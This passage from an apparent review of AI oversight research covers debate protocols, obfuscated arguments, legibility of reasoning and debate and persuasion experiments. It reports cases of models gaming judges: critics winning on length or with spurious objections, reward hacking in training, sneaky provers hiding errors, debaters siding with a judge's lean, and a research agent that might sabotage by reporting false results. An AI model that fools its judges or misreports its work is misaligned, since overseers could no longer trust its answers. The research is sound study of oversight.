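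Barnes and Christiano looked for a visible feature that would let judges recognise obfuscated arguments. The dishonest argument about primes looks odd because it replaces an easy problem with a much harder one, and they did not expect that case to defeat debate. They found nothing equally distinctive in the physics arguments. Length and complexity did not distinguish the dishonest arguments, since honest arguments for the same puzzles were also long and could be undermined by an error in any of many steps. They also considered whether an argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion. But honest debaters often rely on intuitions from experience, and have to construct a different argument for a judge who doesn't share those intuitions.

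As far as the team could tell, someone could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the arguments may be easier to defeat than they seemed. But debate still fails if the honest debater suspects a flaw and can't explain it to the judge.

In theory, a judge needs only one check if a debater can always find the false step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates where one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a mistake. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits (yes-or-no digits), most of which specify where to look. But the analysis assumes all-powerful debaters who can find any error, so the result offers no protection against obfuscated arguments.

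Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or if it could be wrong only by containing many flaws. For example, if a 100-step argument could be wrong only when at least 20 steps were false, checking ten steps at random would catch a wrong version about 90% of the time.

### Making fragile arguments lose

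Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, builds on this idea of robustness. It no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. In the corrected version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover is called Alice and the estimator Bob, and a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate favours Alice's answer.
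2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, Alice wins points from Bob in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses points.
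4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, where more points are at stake.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the debaters compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither side knows which. Bob can say that the answer is almost certainly wrong, that exactly one subclaim fails, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, so Alice wins nothing in the third step. If she then picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

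Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always respond about this well on average, using moderately more computation than Alice. The extra computation rises very steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a correct argument. If 100 steps all have to hold, Bob can give each a 99% chance and still say the conclusion is false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't win much by correcting any of them. The protocol therefore works for a correct answer only if Alice can find a stable argument for it. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

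For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and an argument concludes that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has 100 steps that all have to hold, a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be false, if exactly one step always fails, so ρ is 100.

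A judge can often tell from an argument's structure whether it is stable, so stability is a feature of form. It is more useful than a hedge or a definition because it determines how much checking is needed to expose a wrong argument. But requiring stability also means that Alice loses when her argument is correct but fragile, even if both debaters know the answer. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the new protocol for the rest.

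The first definition of stability mistakenly used conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of the authors found the error and corrected the definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the test for stability an explicit rule. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a claim, and she lists the ones that do. If she lists 66 and the majority in fact doesn't support the claim, at least a quarter of her list is wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie by checking one paper at random. If she lists only 50, a single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

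This protocol works on every question, not just on average over many, and Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose each claim depends on 99 others, the debate goes three levels deep and ρ is 4. An exhaustive check would cover about 970,000 claims. Each debate needs one human judgement. One debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64, and 200 debates catch it at least 95% of the time.

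Those figures assume that human judges are always right. If they rejected true claims one time in a hundred, an honest Alice would fail at least one of the 200 debates about 87% of the time. A rule that rejects an answer after one failure would then reject most correct answers.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through verdicts. If an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to hold, the judges would need to check a large share of them. Debate can therefore keep obfuscated arguments from winning, but it can't tell them apart from equally fragile correct arguments unless judges check many of the steps.

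### Stability and human verdicts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case would require showing that training has taught the agent to debate well, that debating well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps this fraction small during use, and that the company can tolerate that many errors.

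The case that debate produces correct answers depends partly on stability. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows up every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of debate. Training can at best reproduce a slightly altered version of this process, so the case needs evidence that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the process's conclusions. They leave the space for that evidence blank because they are not yet sure how to support the claim. If an argument is unstable, they expect the protocol to return no answer instead of a false one. That is safe, but a system that gave no answer to most of the important questions would be of little use.

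Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. Alice could define a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last one might not notice. Prover-estimator debate deals best with obfuscated arguments, but it may therefore be open to the trick with primes between 0 and 10. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will protect against both.

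All of these protocols depend on human verdicts or on models that imitate them. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, and worry more about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters learn to exploit. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that in some debate problems, each wrong verdict can cause several errors, and the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. By comparison, when a model learns from ordinary labelled examples and a few labels are wrong, the best methods eventually make errors at about the same rate as the labels. The proof for debate concerns mistakes in the worst possible places, so it doesn't refute the hope that random ones will average out.

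Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve but cooperating debaters can, after a fixed number of mistakes. Their debaters have to discover what the judge will accept as proof, whereas earlier theory mostly assumed they knew. Outside mathematics, the judge's standard may be too easy to satisfy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which tests debate as a training method on mathematics, warns that model judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

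## Correct beliefs that are hard to set out as arguments

Debate rules can make a debater state an argument precisely, but only if the debater has one. Barnes and Christiano's impression from physics debates is that experts are often rightly confident of answers they can't justify to a layperson, though they give no count of such cases. They offer two explanations. Experts use concepts that laypeople lack, so a point that takes an expert one line may take pages to spell out. Experts also tend to trust those concepts because of long experience with them, which they can't pass on as a chain of simpler facts.

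Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, such as a proof, from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning because debaters can split a conclusion into smaller claims until the judge can check one. Knowledge of patterns doesn't divide this way. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach will get messy. That feeling is based on all those problems, and a judge who checked one of them would learn almost nothing about the next. An honest debater's suspicion of an obfuscated argument is often this kind of feeling.

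Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check. If so, supervisors who accept only checkable arguments will reject some of their AI systems' correct conclusions.

### Judgement without visible steps

The Go program AlphaGo combines both kinds of knowledge. Its search follows possible sequences of moves, which anyone can replay on a board. Its neural network estimates how promising a position is, based on a huge number of past games, and nobody can turn that estimate into a readable list of reasons. A printout of AlphaGo's reasoning would therefore show the sequences but leave out the knowledge behind the estimates, which is more important.

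Human experts seem to work in a similar way, so asking them for reasons can do harm. A Go master who played only the moves easiest to justify would play worse. An expert may also reach a conclusion by judgement and then make up an argument for it. If somebody refutes that argument, the expert may give up a correct belief.

Suppose an experienced nurse thinks a patient is about to get worse. A doctor asks why, and the nurse mentions a slightly raised temperature. The doctor replies that the reading is within the normal range, and the nurse drops the matter. The doctor never hears the nurse's real reason, which is years of seeing patients who looked like this one.

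Language models can also write reasoning that gives readers little idea of what an answer depends on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each written step affected a model's answer, then tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. The text was a reasonable guide when the answer was wrong but hardly helped when it was correct.

Writing out more reasoning doesn't always help a model either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe or intend, models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the length itself probably caused some of them, even if harder questions also prompt longer reasoning.

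### Safety problems that leaders can't see

Judging arguments by their form can also lead people to reject whole problems. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release one despite a problem they don't understand. On this assumption, solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

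Commenters on the post questioned the assumption about leaders. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead despite obvious problems, solving those problems doesn't bring the release forward by much, nor does making other problems legible delay it much.

The same commenter suggested that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to obscure ones. The commenter asked for concrete examples, and Dai later published a list of problems, some of which had become more legible over the years. The list shows that people can overlook a problem and later take it seriously. But Dai chose the examples, so they can't show how often obscure problems turn out to matter.

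One commenter objected that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is probably a good way to make it clearer. Dai also describes Christiano's counterargument that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. For example, researchers might need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be more valuable to work on.

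Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, ends by suggesting that decision-makers could accept that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers understand, and be more cautious as a result. This seems sensible and doesn't require explaining each problem, but it gives them no way to tell a real problem from an imaginary one, or to decide when they have been cautious enough.

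### What legible reasoning costs in accuracy

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of how training for correctness alone can make a model's solutions harder to check. Researchers at OpenAI first trained a language model on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model wrote before the training.

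The team then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct. The prover then writes solutions in either a helpful role, where it should be right and convincing, or a sneaky role, where it should be wrong and convincing. Its reward R is:

R = c × h × V if V is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise

V is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score in its batch. The value of c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A new verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

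By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before it, and the prover was right much more often. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. This gap is known as the legibility tax.

The reward formula may explain part of the tax. A helpful solution with a below-average score earns −1 even if its answer is right, which discourages correct answers that the prover can't make convincing. But the results were worse when the team stopped checking answers and rewarded convincingness alone, with the prover's accuracy falling below 20% in early rounds.

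Errors in the sneaky solutions also became subtler over successive rounds of the game, and contractors caught fewer of them, although the team warns that this test had design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. A model they trained with a method similar to the original was right only 22.3% of the time.

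This result suggests that making explanations legible need not reduce accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model also keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so about 43% of its solutions are arguments for a wrong answer. And because the rewriting model is not the solver, its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached the answer.

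In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could follow. They cut off the model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models continue from each point. The original model received a higher reward when the others reached the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of reasoning problems.

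| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Reward for reasoning others can follow | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Reward for reasoning others can follow, then separate training on correct answers | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Rewarding only reasoning that others could follow lowered scores by two to three points. Adding separate training on correct answers more than made up for this drop, though the models still scored 1.0 and 1.6 points below those rewarded only for correct answers. Combining both goals in a single reward worked much less well. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from how developers train for legibility.

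A reader may also struggle with reasoning that switches between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested a reward for staying in one language, which left a small model's maths results about the same and slightly lowered its coding results. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues prevented a model from switching out of Chinese as it worked. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on one set of maths problems but rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

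The most accurate models don't always write the reasoning that helps weaker models most. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models partial reasoning from 12 larger ones and checked how often the small models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped, and the correlation between accuracy and usefulness across all 12 was −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both.

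Making reasoning more complete and easier to follow sometimes makes it longer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model they had trained to keep its reasoning short, which had made the reasoning less complete and harder to follow. Further training on science questions recovered 56% of that loss and reversed about 20% of the reduction in length. This training rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the model's output, without using a judge's opinion of how readable it was. Accuracy held steady or improved on the two other sets of questions where they tested it.

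The newer results make a large, unavoidable tax look unlikely, at least for maths and logic, where a correct answer normally has a written solution. They provide much less evidence about knowledge that comes from recognising patterns. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which is easy for most people but very hard to justify in words.

### Track records as a substitute for argument

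People can be just as confident when their intuitions are wrong as when they are right, so a judge has good reason to give little weight to an intuition with no track record. If judges accepted every claim of the form "I can't explain it, but I'm sure", an AI system could get any false claim accepted by phrasing it that way. Judges can use track records to decide which unexplained claims to accept.

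Suppose the nurse has kept a list of every patient who seemed about to get worse. Of 40 such patients, 25 did get worse within a day, compared with 10% of all patients on the ward. The nurse's concern raises the odds of a patient getting worse from 0.11 to 1.67, a likelihood ratio of 15. The form filter in the earlier example of 1,000 claims had a ratio of about 2.7 before anyone gamed it. The doctor should take the nurse's warnings seriously, even though 15 of the 40 were wrong and the nurse can't explain any individual case. The list has to include every warning, because people tend to remember the ones that came true.

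This works because the nurse finds out the next day who was right. Two Go masters who disagree about a position can also play it out. Two researchers who disagree about the long-term risks of AI have no comparable way to settle it, and neither has a long record of similar predictions. Track records therefore help least with the illegible problems that worry Dai most.

For AI systems, developers can build a track record quickly by asking a new model thousands of questions with known answers. They could also ask for probabilities and score them with the logarithmic rule used in the debates.

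But oversight is hardest on questions whose answers nobody can check, and the record can't include those. A model might learn to be accurate where developers can check its answers and merely plausible elsewhere. Asking it to predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet would be a better test, because the results don't exist when the model responds but become available later.

### Training models to explain themselves better

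*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* (2026) proposes reducing the problem by training models to communicate better. It separates articulacy, the ability to write precisely and readably, from truthfulness. Its examples come from coding agents, which invent terms such as "end-of-episode parallelization", call the same document by several names, and write as if the reader had followed every earlier step. They possibly do this because the judge models used in training often see the whole transcript, and so don't penalize an agent for leaving out context that a human reader needs. A commenter suggests showing the judge only a random fragment, which would reward text that makes sense by itself.

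The proposal is to create a public benchmark of how articulate AI systems are, which developers could compete on. Better writing would help people supervise systems whose work they find hard to follow. It would also make misleading statements easier to interpret, because bad writing would no longer be a likely explanation for them.

Making models more articulate could reduce false rejections of claims that have a good argument behind them. It would help less with judgements like the nurse's, where a fluent model might just make up a more convincing reason. The proposal mentions the risk that models would become more persuasive. A commenter adds that when the truth is unwelcome, a model could state either the truth or a pleasant falsehood clearly, and both would score well on a rubric for clarity.

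Another commenter doubts that models can learn to write for people by explaining things to weaker models, because weaker models misunderstand things in different ways than people do. The prover-verifier results are some evidence against this, because training with a small verifier also helped human contractors. But those results were on grade-school maths, where the reader needs little context.

### How to measure what the filter loses

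The legibility tax measures how much less accurate a model becomes when its training also rewards legibility, not how many correct claims a judge rejects. To count those rejections, researchers would need to record what experts believe before asking them for an argument.

Researchers could ask experts questions that the researchers already know the answers to, and have the experts state how confident they are. The experts would then have 30 minutes to write an argument for their answer, and a layperson would read it and accept or reject the answer. If the experts gave 100 correct answers with at least 90% confidence and laypeople rejected 40 of them, the false rejection rate would be 40%. The researchers would also have to count how many wrong answers the laypeople accepted.

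Other laypeople could see the same answers with each expert's track record in place of an argument. If they accepted fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer correct ones, then requiring an argument loses knowledge that a track record preserves. Giving some experts three hours to write would show how many arguments only needed more time. An editor could also rewrite some arguments to show which claims lack a good argument and which ones laypeople reject because of imperfect English or cautious wording.

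The questions would have to include some that experts answer mainly from experience, such as whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous, which a biopsy would settle. If laypeople rejected many more correct answers to these questions than to maths problems of similar difficulty, that would support Barnes and Christiano's view that the gap comes partly from how experts know things.

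## Debate and persuasion experiments where the right answer is known

Experimenters who know the right answer to a question can count how often judges accept a wrong one. Since 2023, several teams have done this for debate and consultancy, at first with people arguing and later mostly with language models. Judges have usually accepted fewer wrong answers with debate than with consultancy. The exceptions show when a critic protects a judge from a persuasive wrong answer.

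### Arguments about a story the judge can't read

The early experiments gave debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people who could read the story argued in front of judges who couldn't. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

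Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. In each debate, one model argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. In consultancy, a single model argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

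| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model, which couldn't see the story, pick the version most likely to persuade the judge. This selection used no information about which answer was right. In debates, model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the right answer improved more. In consultancy, where the model has no opponent, judges became less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones.

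Quotations may be part of the reason. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. A model with the right answer could probably find a supporting passage easily, while its opponent had to take one out of context. Verified quotations are therefore a rare example of a feature of an argument's form that is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, and few arguments outside reading tests include anything so easy to check.

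Hiding the story may also exaggerate the benefit of debate, since debaters can help just by passing on facts the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge model that answered the question itself.

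### Checking a criticism or repeating it

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, the same model also played a critic who could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

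The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%. The team also reviewed judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked the solutions themselves, for example by working through the problem.

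| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

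Debate clearly helped the first three pairings, although the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. It had no measurable effect on the other two. Where it helped, it cut the rate of false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of false rejections roughly unchanged. Consultancy had made judges more willing to approve solutions, whether right or wrong.

A useful critic gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program fails, and the judges that benefited worked through such objections. With gpt-oss, the judge mostly summarised the proposer and critic, and it checked solutions far less often than without a critic. A judge that repeats "the critic found an error" without looking for the error is judging the criticism by its form.

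The critics in the last two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they could offer little help. Elasky and colleagues think debate needs both a critic with better judgement and a judge that checks. Their five pairings can't show which matters more, because both were missing in the same two. Pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check would help separate the two effects.

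In the pairings where debate helped, judges who had read a single criticism reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as they did after further rounds of argument. Stopping after one criticism takes fewer resources, but it also means that the back-and-forth of debate, which in theory narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it, contributed almost nothing.

### Training against a judge

Experiments with fixed models can't show whether a judge stays reliable once a model is being trained to win its approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this on competition maths. The team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve problems and rewarded it according to a weaker judge model's approval. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model was also trained to act as a critic, and was rewarded more in that role the less the judge approved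 of the solution. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set either reward.

Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. The peaks were close, but afterwards accuracy held up with the critic and declined without it. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

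The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Since the model could already solve most of the problems, many of those wins were probably against correct solutions. The team fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also kept critics from fully explaining complicated errors. According to the team, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

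Extra rounds helped more here than in the experiments with fixed models. When the judge was even weaker, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

### Judges who start with a belief

Human judges often have a view before the argument begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims about topics such as how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. The study used scientific papers to determine which claims were true. GPT-4o argued both sides in debate and one side in consultancy, and had sources to cite in both formats.

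Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy with consultancy fell further, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Only AI judges assessed the study's climate claims, so the results don't show whether debate helps people who doubt climate science.

The number of sessions of each kind lets us calculate how much evidence a judge's agreement with the consultant provided.

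| | Judges agreeing with right answers | Judges agreeing with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 1.6 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |

The consultant persuaded people of both right and wrong answers, so they agreed more often, but their agreement became less informative. The persuasive system in the earlier example of 1,000 claims had the same effect. In debate, the ratio for the answer judges chose rose from 1.7 to 2.3.

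Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

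Part of the rise may not come from judges being persuaded by the truth. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, and guessing would produce 53 or more right answers about 9% of the time. A separate group read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, which makes a real benefit more likely, but the discussion added nothing further. Combining judges' separate verdicts by vote worked better than discussion, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%.

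Judges who had read a debate were right more often when they were confident. Overall, 61% of their answers were correct, compared with 74% of the answers they rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence. Supervisors could use these ratings to decide which verdicts to review.

The AI judges mostly knew the answers already, so they had less to learn from debate, and it could mislead them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In some experiments, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a false belief. Those results were also mixed and are harder to interpret, because a judge that ignores a good argument may only be following instructions.

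Putting AI judges in groups could make their judgments worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound.

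### Models arguing against their own views

Debate relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Experiments usually test this by making a model defend a wrong answer, although the model might believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, instead compared arguments that matched a model's own view with arguments that didn't. They took a model's view to be the answer it gave most often in five attempts, and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. Of 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, 145 remained. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment is about sincerity and can't measure truth directly.

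Four models debated one another on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. All four did better when they argued for their own view, both in debate and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard.

The judge's own opinions could also explain why debaters won more often when arguing for their own view. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 84% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' views, which seems likely for models with similar training, it would favor those views even if the debaters argued both sides equally well.

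GPT-5-chat compared single arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, judging which was more relevant, which was clearer and which had better evidence. It generally preferred the argument that went against the writing model's own view. For clarity and relevance, this was true of all four models. So the arguments that won less often were generally rated better on the sort of criteria that a rubric might contain.

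These ratings are weak evidence about quality. The only rater was one AI model, which had to name a winner without giving reasons. It saw each argument outside its debate, so it couldn't tell whether an objection had answered what the opponent said. None of the criteria covered whether the argument was correct or its evidence genuine.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the effort of lying may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they aren't sure this applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that the less popular side of a dilemma needs more explanation and examples, whoever defends it. Researchers could check by comparing arguments for the same side from a model that holds the view and one that doesn't. If the insincere arguments still scored higher, a rubric for clarity and evidence would be rewarding models for saying what they don't believe.

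Two other results from the study suggest caution about model debates. When the researchers told a model that the judge leaned the other way, it often chose to argue for the judge's side instead of its own. In debates where the models took turns, the judge favoured whichever model spoke second in almost every pairing, which Kovařík and Carey identified as a warning sign.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

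A judge who checks an argument can still go wrong by looking only for support. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4 and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before making a final judgement. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

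After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat. But their final accuracy was about 74%, which is about what they would have scored by accepting every answer without checking.

Their explanations show that this happened because many participants found nothing that contradicted the model and counted that in its favour. This was probably a weak argument from ignorance, like the one from the drug trial with too few patients, because a layperson with 20 minutes to check a claim about surgery or evidence law had little chance of finding an error.

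Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. When a judge asks a system how to test its claims, the response therefore makes the claims look falsifiable but may steer the judge away from the mistake.

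Recchia and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model did better on exam questions than either the people or the model alone. Participants who got a question right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. (Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations.) That strategy gets good scores without anyone having to notice a mistake in the model's reasoning, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

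### Persuading people with more facts

Large persuasion trials resemble consultancy, because nobody argues for the other side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds. The positions were matters of opinion, but the chatbots also made factual claims, and the researchers checked 466,769 of them using a model with web search. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

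Chatbots told to focus on facts and evidence changed people's views 27% more than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. They were also more persuasive than chatbots that used stories or moral appeals. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The most persuasive models became less accurate when they made more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to nine or more. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

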